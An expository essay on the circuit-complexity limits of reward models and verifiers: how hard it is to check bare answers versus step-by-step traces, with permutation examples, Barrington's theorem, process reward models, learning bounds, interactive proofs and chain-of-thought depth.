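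Many benchmarks have few possible answers. A multiple-choice question usually has four or five. Every answer to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a common test for language models, is an integer from 0 to 999. A scalar reward model that accepted only the right integer could solve the whole examination by checking all 1,000 possible answers to each question in parallel, with one pass per answer. The examination has a fixed size, so no theorem about growing n rules this out, but the model would have to be very capable to verify bare answers this way.

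Circuit theorists have long written exhaustive search in this form. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) gives a circuit that looks for a clique, a set of k vertices all joined to one another. It has one AND gate for each set of k vertices and an OR gate on top. With 1,000 vertices and k = 3, it has about 166 million AND gates, but for fixed k the number of gates grows only polynomially with the size of the graph. Negating the output for k = 3 gives a circuit for "this graph contains no triangle". So a bare claim that no solution exists can be in AC0 when the number of candidates grows polynomially. The last row of the table concerns searches where it grows exponentially.

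When k grows with the graph, the number of sets is no longer polynomial. Chukhin proves that AND and OR circuits of any fixed depth h then need n^(Ω(k)) gates, for k up to about n^(1/(h−1)), so they cannot do much better than trying every set. The proof does not cover threshold gates, so it leaves TC0 open.

### Shuffling five objects

The smallest clean example of a bare answer that one pass probably cannot check uses permutations of five objects. Let a send 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, and let b swap 1 and 2. A question is a string of a's and b's, applied from left to right, and the answer lists where 1 to 5 end up.

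For the string ababab, the correct answer is [1,5,2,3,4]. One round of ab leaves 1 in place, because a sends it to 2 and b sends it back. The same round moves 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 2. These four objects form a loop, so moving each one three places forward in three rounds is the same as moving it one place back. So 2 ends at 5, 3 at 2, 4 at 3 and 5 at 4.

Now suppose the response to be judged is [1,5,2,4,3], which is wrong in the last two entries. The verifier can catch this error with a shortcut that, unlike the one above, doesn't need the string to have a repeating pattern. Without either shortcut, it would seem to have to follow the objects letter by letter. Each b is one swap and each a amounts to four, so the total number of swaps is odd exactly when the number of b's is odd. The string has three b's, so the correct result must take an odd number of swaps. The claimed answer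 sends 2 to 5, 5 to 3 and 3 to 2, which takes two swaps. A threshold circuit can count the b's, detect the mismatch and reject the claim.

The incorrect response [1,5,3,4,2] would pass that test because it makes one swap, 2 with 5, and one is odd. Checking parity rules out 60 of the 120 permutations but does not distinguish among the other 60. On a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims, where the false ones are random, a scorer that used only parity would be right about 75% of the time.

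*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that trained models learn shortcuts on state-tracking problems, which work at the training lengths but fail beyond them. The paper is motivated by everyday tasks, such as tracking which item is in which slot after a series of moves, or the value of a field after many edits. A language model usually reads each event correctly but has difficulty combining the events.

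### Barrington's theorem

The general five-object problem is NC1-complete, which follows from a theorem about branching programs. A branching program is a list of instructions, each of which reads one input bit and updates the machine's state according to that bit. The program's width is the number of states. David Barrington proved in *Bounded Width Branching Programs* (1986) that programs of width 5 and polynomial length recognise exactly the languages in NC1, refuting a conjecture by Borodin and others. Such programs can therefore decide whether a long string has more 1s than 0s, which is surprising because five states cannot store the count.

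The proof builds logic gates out of permutations, and UMass' *Lecture 17* gives it in a few lines. Let c send 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 3, 1, 5, 2, 4. To compute "x and y", use four instructions:

1. Apply a if x = 1.
2. Apply c if y = 1.
3. Undo a if x = 1.
4. Undo c if y = 1.

If x is 0, only the second and fourth instructions act, and they cancel. If y is 0, the first and third cancel. If both are 1, the four instructions do not cancel, because a and c do not commute, and the result is [3,5,2,1,4]. So the objects move if and only if x and y are both 1.

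This result is also a single loop through all five objects, like a and c. Relabelling the objects turns any such loop into any other, so the output of one gate can replace a or c in the next. Appending the inverse of the loop computes NOT, because the objects then move exactly when they would previously have stayed put. AND and NOT together are enough to build an OR gate.

Each level of gates quadruples the length of the instruction list, so a formula with ten levels needs at most about a million instructions, and one of depth log₂ n needs about n². The input bits determine which permutations occur in the list, so the formula's value depends only on where five objects end up after a polynomial number of moves. Each move can be written as a sequence of a's and b's, which together generate all 120 permutations.

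The five-object problem is also no harder than NC1. Composition is associative, so a circuit can combine neighbouring permutations in pairs, using the same kind of binary tree that combines bits. The circuit's depth therefore grows only logarithmically with the string's length.

There are only 120 possible answers, so the argument from the previous part applies with 120 copies of the verifier. If a forward pass could verify bare answers to the five-object problem at every length, TC0 would equal NC1.

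The construction fails with four objects. The four-instruction trick produces a commutator, and with only four objects, three nested rounds of commutators always leave everything in place. Groups with this property are called solvable. Constant-depth methods exist for solvable groups, so the four-object problem is in TC0. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) concludes that, if TC0 ≠ NC1, transformers with logarithmic precision can only track state whose group structure is solvable. It is unknown whether they can track all such state.

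### From permutations to paths, programs and searches

The five-object problem also shows why bare claims about directed graphs are hard to verify. A string of n letters can be turned into a graph with n + 1 columns of five vertices, one vertex per position. For each letter, five arrows run from one column to the next, connecting each position to the one where the letter sends it. The string sends 2 to 5 exactly when a path leads from vertex 2 in the first column to vertex 5 in the last. For ababab, the graph has 35 vertices and 30 arrows.

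If each vertex in a directed graph has at most one outgoing arrow, checking whether one vertex leads to another involves following a single path with no choices. Even so, if TC0 circuits could solve this problem for every such graph, NC1 would be contained in TC0. When vertices can have more than one outgoing arrow, the problem is NL-complete.

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, reduce the problem further, to one with only two possible answers. The input is a shuffled list of arrows that form two separate chains of equal length, followed by a starting vertex. The model must name the last vertex of the chain containing that starting vertex. They prove that if TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer with logarithmic precision and a fixed number of layers can always do this in one step. For every number of layers, there is a chain length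 and a distribution of examples on which the success rate stays a fixed amount below 1, whatever the weights.

That theorem is about a model that produces an answer, but it also applies to a reward model that ranks answers, because there are only two candidates. This holds even though each arrow is trivial to read and the answer is a single token.

Claims about a program's output are at least as hard. A program with a polynomial step limit can follow arrows, evaluate formulas or simulate any circuit of polynomial size. If the response states only what the program prints, a verifier that was always right could decide every problem in P. Without a step limit, no algorithm could verify every such claim, because it would have to decide whether programs halt. The P-complete row concerns arbitrary programs, and many programs that people ask about are short or regular enough to predict.

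The last row is the hardest. To confirm that no assignment satisfies a formula with 100 variables, a naive verifier would have to rule out 2¹⁰⁰ candidates. The algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis is only modestly faster. Chukhin and colleagues report that it decides 3-SAT formulas with n variables and O(n) clauses in 2^(O(n/√log n)) steps. At a million variables, √log₂ n is about 4.5, so the exponent shrinks only by about that factor, ignoring constants, and the running time is still far from polynomial.

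### Why long answers can escape

The argument from trying every answer works only if the number of possible answers is polynomial. A tour of 50 vertices can take about 3 × 10⁶² forms, so a circuit with one copy of the verifier for each tour would be far too large to build. In that case, an easy check implies nothing about how hard the tour is to find. A long answer can also hold more information than a short one, so it can serve as its own certificate.

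A long response is not necessarily easier to verify. Suppose a question lists 1,000 nested formulas and the response gives their 1,000 values. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible responses, but knowing some of the values does not help check the others. If 999 of the formulas are trivial, the verifier still has to evaluate the remaining one, so this task is as hard as the bare row in the table. To escape the argument, a response must let the verifier check it with many small tests that can run in parallel.

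A response can prove that a path from s to t exists by listing the path. It can prove that no path exists by listing a set of vertices that contains s but not t, and the verifier then checks that no edge leads out of the set. Both checks are in AC0, although deciding either claim without such a list is NL-complete.

Certificates can also replace a serial computation with an unrelated, shallower one. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 through a chain of divisions, each using the previous remainder. If a response instead states that the answer is 18 and adds 4 · 252 − 5 · 198 = 18, the verifier only has to check that equation and that 18 divides both numbers. Any common divisor must divide the left side, so none can exceed 18. When no such trick is available, as with the five-object problem, the response can list every intermediate state.

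No known kind of certificate is always short for claims that no solution exists. If every unsatisfiable formula had a certificate of polynomial length, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt. A response can prove unsatisfiability by deriving a contradiction from the clauses, and a shallow circuit can check every line of the derivation at once. But in resolution, the simplest proof system of this kind, some formulas require exponentially long derivations, such as the formula stating that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no sharing. Checking such a derivation would be easy relative to its length, but no policy could write it out.

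The definition of a correct response also matters, because a certificate makes verification easy at every length only if the definition requires the certificate to be valid. If a response counts as correct whenever its final answer is right, as in the labels used to train outcome classifiers, a verifier has to accept right answers with faulty certificates. Someone could then attach the same nonsense certificate to every answer, and telling the right answers from the wrong ones would be as hard as if there were no certificates.

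### A reward model that recognises Hamiltonian cycles

In July 2025, Razin and colleagues tested whether a reward model can learn to check answers it cannot produce. They chose Hamiltonian cycles because a proposed cycle is easy to check, but unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find such a cycle in every graph that has one.

Each question listed the vertices and edges of a ten-vertex graph. To guarantee a cycle, the researchers started with a random tour of the vertices, then added each of the remaining 35 possible edges with probability 0.2. Each question came with two responses that listed all the vertices in some order, but only the preferred response followed an edge of the graph at every step, including the one back to the start. The researchers used 1,000 examples for training and 200 for testing.

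The starting point was Pythia-1B, an open language model with one billion parameters. The researchers trained two kinds of reward model from it with the Bradley–Terry loss, for 15 passes over the data. The explicit kind is the scalar reward model described earlier, with a linear map on the last vector. The implicit kind has no such map. Its reward is

r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ),

where π is the language model in training, π₀ is the model before training and β was 0.01. The reward is high if training has made the response more probable. Since π is still a language model, it can also generate tours, so the researchers could test checking and finding in the same network.

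| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Valid cycles generated | Not applicable | 0 |

These are averages over three random seeds, with a standard deviation below 0.008. On 200 test pairs, the explicit models made about four mistakes and the implicit ones between one and two. The generation test sampled one tour for each of the 1,200 graphs, including those from training. All 1,200 attempts failed, which puts the success rate below roughly 0.25%.

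The formula for the implicit reward explains how the two results can both be true. When a response's probability rises by a factor of e, its reward rises by β. If the original model produces a valid tour once in a billion attempts, the trained model can give that tour a clearly higher reward than an invalid one and still produce it fewer than three times in a billion. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that an implicit reward model can separate correct from incorrect responses by a margin δ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β).

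The experiment supports the Hamiltonian-cycle row of the table, since gradient training found weights that perform the check in one pass, or something close to it. It is hard to judge how close, because the researchers do not report how they chose the invalid tours. The graphs have about 17 of the 45 possible edges on average. If the invalid tours were random orderings, about six of their ten steps would cross a missing edge, and a model could tell valid tours from invalid ones by roughly estimating how many steps follow edges. Such a model might well accept a tour with only one missing edge, so tours of that kind would be a stricter test.

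Accuracy in this experiment also means ranking the valid tour above the invalid one for the same graph. It doesn't measure whether a single cut-off would separate valid from invalid tours across all graphs, which the definition of verification above requires. Every graph also contained a cycle, so no response had to claim that none exists. A graph with ten vertices has only 181,440 possible tours. Results were similar with 8 and 12 vertices and with sparser and denser graphs, but this range is too narrow to show how accuracy changes with size.

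## Checking a solution whose steps are written out

A single pass probably cannot check the bare answer to the five-object problem at every length. The check becomes easy if the response also lists where the objects are after each letter. Each line of this list follows from the line before by a fixed rule, so a circuit can test all the lines at once and combine the results with an AND gate.

### The permutation example, line by line

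This example uses the string ababab again, with the wrong answer [1,5,2,4,3]. The letter a sends 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, and b swaps 1 and 2. This time the response includes a line after every letter.

| Line | Letter | Response | Correct continuation of the line above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | [2,3,4,5,1] | [2,3,4,5,1] |
| 2 | b | [1,3,4,5,2] | [1,3,4,5,2] |
| 3 | a | [2,4,5,1,3] | [2,4,5,1,3] |
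| 4 | b | [1,4,5,3,2] | [1,4,5,2,3] |
| 5 | a | [2,5,1,4,3] | [2,5,1,4,3] |
| 6 | b | [1,5,2,4,3] | [1,5,2,4,3] |

Line 0 is [1,2,3,4,5], and entry i of each later line t should be the place where letter t sends entry i of line t − 1. Between lines 3 and 4, b should swap the 1 and the 2 and leave the other entries alone. The response gets the last two entries of line 4 wrong, so that line breaks the rule. Lines 5 and 6 pass because they follow correctly from line 4, even though they don't show where the objects really are.

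Each check involves one letter and two lines. The letter has 2 possible values and each line has 120, which gives 2 × 120 × 120 = 28,800 combinations, so a lookup table of fixed size can do the check. A string of a million letters needs a million copies of the table, but no more depth.

If line 0 is right and every check passes, then every line is right, including the last. A wrong final answer therefore guarantees at least one failed check, even when the answer is [1,5,3,4,2], which the parity shortcut could not catch. A response can also fail checks and still give the right final answer. For example, it could make the same mistake in line 4 and then write the objects' actual positions, [2,5,1,3,4], in line 5. Lines 4 and 5 would both fail.

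A transformer can carry out this procedure in a few layers. Attention fetches the letter and the previous line, a feed-forward network compares them with the current line, and a final attention head detects failures. If a failed check's relevance score is 14 points higher than a passed check's, the softmax puts more than half its weight on a single failure among a million lines. The vector at the last token can then record whether any check failed.

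*Verifying Proofs in Constant Depth* (Beyersdorff, Datta and colleagues, 2013) uses partial products in the same way for any finite group, but its circuit runs in the opposite direction. It reads the partial products and outputs the string they belong to, by computing which move leads from each line to the next. For lines 3 and 4 above, that move sends 2 to 1, 1 to 3 and 3 to 2, which is neither a nor b. Each letter of the output depends on only two lines, so constant depth is enough even with two-input gates, a class called NC0. Majority has no NC0 proof system of this kind, although a single threshold gate computes it. So how hard a problem is to solve doesn't determine how local its proofs can be.

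### Any polynomial-time computation as a table

The same idea works for every step-by-step computation. A Turing machine, the standard model of such computation, has a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite set of states, one of which is current at any time. Its computation can be written as a table in which each row shows the whole tape after one step, with the current state marked on the cell under the head. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin used tables like this, called tableaux, in the early 1970s to show that satisfiability is NP-complete.

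In one step, the machine changes only the cell under its head, and the head moves by at most one cell. The contents of a cell therefore depend only on the three nearest cells in the row above:

cell(t + 1, j) = F( cell(t, j − 1), cell(t, j), cell(t, j + 1) ),

where the machine's rules determine F. A circuit can check a complete tableau with three kinds of test:

1. The first row contains the input, with the machine in its starting state.
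2. Every later cell has the value that F gives.
3. In the last row, the machine has stopped and the tape shows the claimed output.

For a machine with three tape symbols and ten states, a cell has 33 possible contents (a symbol alone, or a symbol with a state). A table for the second test covers four cells, so it has 33⁴ rows, about 1.2 million, regardless of the computation's length. Checking a 1,000-step computation takes about a million copies of this table, running in parallel, and one AND gate to combine their outputs. If the number of steps is polynomial in the input length, so is the number of copies, and the whole check is in AC0.

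Checking claims about nested formulas, long paths and program outputs is probably outside TC0 when the steps aren't given. If the response includes a tableau, each claim can be checked in AC0. A full tableau also makes NP claims checkable, because it can include a nondeterministic machine's guesses.

Beyersdorff and colleagues, who call the argument folklore, also state it for every problem that a computer can solve. The depth is still constant, but the circuit may be larger than polynomial because the tableau may be. A tableau for a naive search through the assignments of a 100-variable formula has more than 2¹⁰⁰ rows, all of which must be written out before the circuit can check them.

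Instead of copying the whole tape at each step, which no policy would do, a shorter trace has one line per step, with the memory address the program read or wrote and the value it found or stored. A trace of 1,000 steps then takes 1,000 lines instead of a million cells. To check a read at step t, the circuit looks for an earlier step s that wrote the same value to the same address, with no write to that address in between. It can test all pairs of steps in parallel, so the depth is still constant, but the check now depends on the line for step s, which may be much earlier in the trace.

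### What informal proofs leave out

One pass can check a trace this way only if the trace skips no steps, each step is checkable in TC0, the model can find whatever a step refers to, and the input states the task. Informal proofs often fail to meet all four conditions. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes a grading prompt whose list of fatal flaws overlaps heavily with violations of these conditions. Under that prompt, the grader should reject a proof that leaves a key claim unjustified, misses cases, applies a theorem without verifying its hypotheses, or proves something different from what the problem asked.

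A single forward pass can still check a solution that skips a few steps at a time. If a trace for 1,024 letters has a line only after every tenth letter, only 1,024 different strings fit between two lines, so a lookup table still works. In general, gaps of about log n letters are safe. If the gaps grow like √n, each check is itself a five-object problem with √n letters and no written steps. Unless TC0 = NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve that problem at every length. A phrase like "it follows easily that" can stand in for a gap of either size.

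Some steps are hard to check even when they are written out. Most textbooks treat "simplifying both sides gives the same expression" as a single step, but checking it may take many operations in sequence if the expressions are deeply nested. "A computer search finds no smaller example" is even harder to check because it asserts that no smaller example exists and doesn't show the search.

A formal proof identifies the earlier lines that each step uses. An informal proof may instead use phrases such as "as in the previous case" or "by a standard compactness argument". The theorem that a step relies on may not be in the input, so the model has to know it already and find where the text establishes its hypotheses. For example, the step "the sequence is bounded, so it converges" relies on a theorem about sequences that never decrease. Bounded sequences don't always converge (0, 1, 0, 1, … doesn't),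 so whether the step is valid depends on whether an earlier line, perhaps pages back, shows that the sequence never decreases.

A proof can be sound at every step and still answer an easier question than the one in the prompt, for example by finding all positive solutions when the question asked for all integer solutions. In a tableau, the tests on the first and last rows prevent this. Balcan and colleagues define a verifier as judging each step given the steps before it, and they note that this definition includes no test of whether the reasoning completes the proof. A verifier that did only this could accept a list of true but irrelevant statements.

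The tableau argument therefore does not guarantee that a reward model can check ordinary mathematical prose. The model has to fill each gap between written steps using knowledge stored in its weights and the serial computation its layers can do. This may be enough when the gaps are short.

### Process reward models as trained step checkers

A process reward model replaces the lookup table with a trained network. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have used such models to choose among complete solutions, to search through partial ones and to train policies. In early landmark papers, Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that supervising steps makes reasoning correct more often, and Lightman and colleagues found, in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, that labels for steps worked better than labels for final answers alone.

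The tableau argument is a reason to label steps for local correctness rather than value, because working out a step's value can require solving the rest of the problem.

Even local labelling needs a rule for the steps after the first error. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, a later step counts as incorrect if it takes the earlier error as fact and uses it to advance the argument, but as correct if it only restates or organises the reasoning so far. If one step falsely reports a dog's bark and a later step uses the bark to choose an answer, both are incorrect, and the later step is given the same error type as the first. By this rule, lines 5 and 6 of the permutation trace are incorrect, although each follows from the line before.

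Labels of this kind can be harder to predict in one pass than local ones. In the permutation trace, every line depends on the one before, so a line is tainted exactly when it or an earlier line fails its check, and one OR gate can compute that from the check results. In an argument with many branches, the verifier must decide whether a chain of references leads from the false step to the current one. This is the path problem in a directed graph, which is NL-complete.

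Marking only the first error avoids this difficulty. Step t is the first error exactly when its check fails and all earlier checks pass, so a circuit that already has the result of every local check needs only one more level to find the first error. The definition in Balcan and colleagues' framework lets a verifier output anything after the first faulty step, so marking the first error is enough.

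A process reward model must also combine its step scores into one score for the solution. Comparing the lowest step score with a threshold is equivalent to a logical AND, since the solution passes only if every step does. Multiplying the scores gives the probability that all steps are correct, provided the errors are independent. The product penalizes long solutions, which is right if each step carries its own risk of error but too harsh if an unfamiliar style slightly lowers every step's score.

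If a solution is accepted only when every step passes, an imperfect checker is more likely to reject a correct solution the longer it is. A checker that wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps, independently of one another, rejects 63% of correct solutions with 100 steps. But if a solution has one false step and the checker misses 1% of false steps, that step passes 1% of the time, whatever the solution's length.

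### Benchmarks for finding the first error

In most step-checking benchmarks, the task is to locate the first error. *FaithSieve* (2026), which studies whether formal verification can provide evidence of where that error is, traces the task to the BIG-Bench Mistake dataset. The system receives a problem and a proof divided into steps, and must output "correct" or the number of the first erroneous step. Binary accuracy is the share of proofs that the system correctly classifies as valid or invalid. Exact accuracy counts an invalid proof only if the system also gives the right step number.

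Binary accuracy and exact accuracy can differ greatly. Suppose half the proofs in a test are valid and each invalid one has ten steps. A system that correctly classifies every proof as valid or invalid, but guesses the step at random, has a binary accuracy of 100% and an exact accuracy of 55%. A system that always outputs "correct" gets 50% on both. An outcome classifier gives no step number, so only binary accuracy applies to it.

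*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) uses two benchmarks of this kind, ProcessBench and Hard2Verify, in which people marked the first error in mathematical solutions. It tests a verifier that writes out its own analysis before giving a verdict, and it distinguishes two mistakes on faulty solutions. The verifier may accept every step, which lets a bad solution through. Or it may reject the solution but point to the wrong step, which matters mainly when someone wants to repair the solution or reward the correct steps before the error.

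The benchmark VisualProcessBench labels every step, not just the first error, in solutions to problems with images. *Grounding the Score* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the incorrect steps into misread images, faulty logic, miscalculations, wrong background knowledge and incompleteness, and people reviewed part of the result. A step counts as incomplete if it is underspecified or lacks a key detail. A step in such data can therefore be labelled "incorrect" because the policy skipped something, and a process reward model trained on these labels learns to penalise gaps as well as false statements.

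A correct final answer is weak evidence that the steps are correct. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gives judges physics solutions with several kinds of prompt. In one, the judge receives the known correct answer, along with a reminder that a correct final answer can follow an earlier false step, and must find the first erroneous step. In another, the judge sees none of the later steps and must decide whether the current step is the first to introduce an error. This second task is similar to the local check in the permutation trace.

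### How many labelled solutions a step checker needs

The circuit argument shows that suitable checks exist but not how much data it takes to learn them. Balcan and colleagues address this in their 2025 paper. The learner has a set H of candidate verifiers, one of which, h*, classifies every step correctly.

Their simpler goal concerns solutions from a fixed distribution, each labelled with its first faulty step. The learner picks any candidate that makes no mistakes on m training examples. A candidate that errs on at least a fraction ε of solutions gets through all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. Adding this up over all of H shows that

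m = (1/ε) · ( ln |H| + ln(1/δ) )

examples are enough to bring the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With 2¹⁰⁰ candidates and ε = δ = 0.01, that comes to about 7,400 labelled solutions.

A second bound replaces ln |H| with d · log T, where T is the maximum number of steps and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the candidates can label in every possible way. Increasing T from 10 to 1,000 only triples log T, so the number of examples required grows slowly with the length of the solution.

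For neural networks, the first bound is far too loose to be useful. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so the formula requires more than a trillion examples. The billion-parameter reward model learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles from 1,000 examples.

A more serious weakness is that when a policy retries after each rejection, its traces soon stop following the fixed distribution. The paper's stronger goal, trustable verification, is to reject every faulty trace on most problems, and it assumes a fixed distribution only for the problems.

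Trustable verification takes surprisingly few training problems if each problem has only a few correct traces and the learner sees them all. The learner can then make its own faulty examples by following a correct trace and replacing the next step with each possible wrong one. A six-letter permutation problem has one correct trace, and each line has 120 possible values. This gives six correct prefixes and 6 × 119 = 714 faulty ones. A verifier that judges all 720 correctly cannot accept any wrong trace for that string, because every wrong trace begins with one of the faulty prefixes. The formula above again gives the number of training problems needed.

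A search can also use such a verifier to solve the problem. It tries all 120 possible first lines, keeps the one that passes, and continues with the next line, for at most 720 calls in total. Balcan and colleagues prove that verifying and generating are equivalent in this sense when there is one correct trace and few possible steps. This is consistent with the limit on a single pass, because the search must settle each line before starting the next. The equivalence fails when a single step can take exponentially many forms, as when the step is a complete assignment to a formula's variables.

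Most mathematical problems have many correct proofs, but a training set typically contains only one or two of them. The learner can then follow the rule of accepting a trace only if every candidate verifier consistent with the data accepts it. As long as the correct verifier h* is among the candidates, the learner never accepts a faulty trace. But the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of candidates, |H|, instead of log |H|.

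To see why, suppose all traces for one problem fall into |H| groups, and every trace in one unknown group is faulty. A correct training example rules out only its own group as the faulty one. If the training data cover a quarter of the groups, a verifier that accepts half of all correct traces must accept some from groups that are not in the training data, and one of those groups may be the faulty one.

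Some sets of candidates don't have this problem. Suppose a proof is correct when it uses only permitted axioms, and any subset of n possible axioms could be the permitted set. There are then 2ⁿ candidates, one for each subset. But each correct proof shows that all the axioms it uses are permitted, so a number of examples proportional to n is enough. Formal proof systems resemble this case more closely than informal mathematics does.

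### Two kinds of mistake

*Verify to Amplify* drops the assumption that traces come from a fixed distribution. Traces arrive one at a time in any order, even one chosen by an adversary, and after each verdict the learner is told where the first error was. A soundness mistake means accepting a faulty step, and a completeness mistake means rejecting a sound one. Soundness mistakes are usually worse, because later steps can build on the error, while a rejected step often requires only another attempt.

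If both kinds of mistake count equally, the learner can follow the majority of the candidates that have been right so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most log₂ |H| mistakes. If the learner may never accept a faulty step, it may have to make as many as |H| − 1 mistakes. The paper's bound for the cases in between gives the following figures for a million candidates.

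| Soundness mistakes allowed | Most mistakes of both kinds together |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| No limit | 19 |

The effect of allowing one soundness mistake can be even larger. Suppose exactly one trace is faulty, and each candidate verifier rejects a different trace. A learner that must never accept the faulty trace has to reject every trace it has not seen before, and each wrong rejection rules out only one candidate. A learner allowed one soundness mistake can accept every trace until it accepts the faulty one, which it can then identify, so it makes only one mistake in total. Requiring perfect soundness may therefore lead to far more mistakes than requiring near-perfect soundness.

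A good step checker also makes a weak policy much stronger. A policy that writes a correct next step half the time completes a correct 20-step solution less than once in a million attempts. If a perfect checker reviews each step and the policy retries after each rejection, it needs about 40 attempted steps on average. For learned checkers, the paper bounds the rate of wrong solutions by a quantity that depends on soundness mistakes, and the combined system may also answer "I don't know". This result requires that every accepted prefix can still lead to a complete solution, so the labels must reflect progress as well as logical correctness.

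The checker should be trained on traces produced in response to its own verdicts. A checker trained only on a perfect verifier's transcripts gets no examples of how the policy behaves after a wrongful rejection, which may be the only time an error appears. Balcan and colleagues construct a case with m transcripts and VC dimension d in which this training leaves a soundness error of order d/m, unless the checker also rejects a constant share of sound steps. Training on the checker's own interactions reduces the soundness error to 1/m, up to logarithmic factors.

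None of these theorems involves circuit depth. They apply to reward models only if H contains a network that can do each check in one pass. The tableau argument shows that this condition holds for complete traces.

### Questioning a prover instead of reading a trace

Some true claims have no trace short enough to be practical. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains both NP and coNP, and a full trace for a problem in PSPACE may be exponentially long. An interactive proof replaces the trace with a conversation. A powerful prover makes a claim, and a weak verifier asks it random questions, each of which the prover must answer before seeing the next.

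The formula "x or y" illustrates the standard technique, the sum-check protocol. The formula is true for three of its four assignments. The polynomial p(x, y) = x + y − xy equals 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, so its values over the four assignments add up to 3. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that they add up to 4.

1. The verifier asks for p(x, 0) + p(x, 1) as a polynomial in x. The true answer is x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. To defend the 4, the prover has to send something else, such as 2x + 1.
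2. The verifier picks a random number for x, say 10. The prover's polynomial gives 21, so the prover now has to defend the claim that p(10, 0) + p(10, 1) = 21. The true sum is 11.
3. The verifier asks for p(10, y) as a polynomial in y. The true answer, 10 − 9y, does not fit the claim, so the prover sends 15 − 9y, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 21.
4. The verifier picks a random y, say 7. The prover's polynomial gives −48, but the verifier can calculate that p(10, 7) = −53, and rejects the claim.

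Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a false claim survives a round only if the verifier happens to pick that point. Real protocols apply the same principle to polynomials of higher degree and calculate modulo a large prime. To show that a formula with 100 variables is unsatisfiable, the prover claims that the total is 0, and the verifier checks this claim in 100 rounds instead of searching through 2¹⁰⁰ assignments.

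The verifier's own arithmetic takes some serial work, but the prover can write that out too. Asking a random question requires no computation, and at the end the verifier can check a tableau of its own calculation in AC0. *Verifying and decoding in constant depth* (Goldwasser, Gutfreund and colleagues, 2007) goes further and shows that verifiers in NC0 are enough for all of PSPACE, as summarised in *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017).

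The serial work remains, because the rounds of the conversation have to happen in order. *Delegating Computation* gives a protocol for any computation that a sufficiently regular family of circuits of size S and depth d can perform. The prover's running time is polynomial in S, and the amount of communication is d times a power of log S, so deeper computations need longer conversations. The verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/2, and 20 repetitions reduce this to less than one in a million.

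A scalar reward model cannot use such a protocol directly, because it reads a finished response and cannot send the prover questions. If the prover above had known in advance that x would be 10, it could have sent (18x + 29)/19 in the first step. This polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, and its value at 10 is 11, the true value. The prover could then have answered every later question honestly and passed.

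Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum also construct a version with one question and one reply, for computations whose depth is at most a power of log n. It uses cryptography to hide from the prover what the verifier is asking, so it protects only against provers with limited computing power. In a language model, the question would go into the prompt and the reply would be the response.

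## What a verifier gains by reasoning before it scores

When a response leaves out the intermediate lines, a reasoning verifier can write them itself. Take the string ababab again, with the bare answer [1,5,3,4,2], which the parity shortcut failed to catch. The verifier starts from [1,2,3,4,5] and writes one line for each letter:

[2,3,4,5,1], [1,3,4,5,2], [2,4,5,1,3], [1,4,5,2,3], [2,5,1,3,4], [1,5,2,3,4].

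The last line differs from the claimed answer in three places, so the verifier rejects the answer. Each line depends only on one letter and the previous line, so a table with 2 × 120 = 240 rows is enough to produce it. If the vocabulary had a token for each of the 120 permutations, checking a string of n letters would take n tokens for the lines and one for the verdict. With an ordinary vocabulary, each line takes several tokens, but the total still grows in proportion to n.

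### How a written token adds depth

Within a single pass, a result can only move up through the layers, so the pass can't compute anything further from the last layer's output. If the model writes that result as a token, the next pass takes it in at the first layer, and every layer can process it again. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. A 61-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can run a computation through 61,000 layers in sequence.

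The TC0 bound still holds for each pass, but m consecutive passes correspond to a circuit about m times as deep. That depth stays constant unless m grows with the input. A verifier limited to writing 2,000 tokens, however long the response, is therefore still in TC0, although it can do far more serial work than a scalar reward model. Sampling 32 analyses and averaging their scores adds no depth, because the 32 chains run in parallel.

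The tokens a verifier writes also have to record its intermediate results. The process model in *ScalePRM* that writes only "correct" or "incorrect" for each step runs one forward pass per step, but its training labels determine every word it writes, so it cannot write down an intermediate result such as a partial product.

### What each budget buys

Let CoT(t) be the class of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve by writing about t(n) tokens on inputs of length n, with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compare it with TIME(t), the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t(n) steps:

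TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ TIME(t² + n²),

where the second inclusion ignores logarithmic factors.

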